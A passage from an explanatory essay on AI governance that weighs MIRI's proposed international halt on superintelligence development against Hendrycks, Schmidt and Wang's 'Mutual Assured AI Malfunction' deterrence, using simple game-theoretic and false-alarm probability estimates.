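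The agreement faces serious objections. Smugglers already supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, so neither side may know how many chips the other has. Better methods also let developers do more with the same chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could do with 10^24 calculations what took 64 times as many four years earlier. MIRI therefore wants to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to work on, then enforce the ban on small groups of researchers, who are much harder to find than a data centre.

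Amodei would object that a halt gives up great benefits and might let an authoritarian government get ahead in secret, but neither objection should persuade someone who agrees with MIRI about the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They think it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but that AI progress could make it less effective if they wait.

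### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to make countries hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The saboteur might start by spying, then corrupt a training run or attack a power supply with malicious software, and bomb the data centre if all else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already close to this position. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly how they would respond and by building data centres away from cities.

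The threat of sabotage would provide the penalty for racing that a prisoner's dilemma requires. With a 30% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 1.4 and mutual restraint is worth 1. Suppose a country whose project is sabotaged ends up with 0.8, because it is back where it started but has lost its data centres. Racing is then worth less on average than mutual restraint if the sabotage would succeed more than two times in three.

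The great advantage of this penalty over a treaty is that nobody has to sign it. But a rival has to notice the project in time, and the decisive progress might come from a better method running in an ordinary-looking data centre. A country could also spread its chips over many sites or put them underground. Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that nobody can mistake, while a project to build superintelligence looks much like a project to build next year's chatbot until very late. Each side would have to decide how much progress justifies attacking a nuclear-armed country.

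False alarms could be common. If each of two governments has a 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to break out, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make this mistake within ten years. Not every mistake would lead to bombing, and a government might begin with sabotage that does little damage. But the victim would not know whether the attack was the whole response or the start of a war.

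MIRI's agreement relies on a similar threat, since its members would use force as a last resort against a country that insisted on building superintelligence. But the members would first have agreed on a limit and let inspectors in, so a suspicious government could ask to see the chips before it attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour inspections, to make their standoff more stable. Two governments that wanted to avoid bombing each other by mistake might therefore start with deterrence and end up negotiating much of what a treaty would contain.
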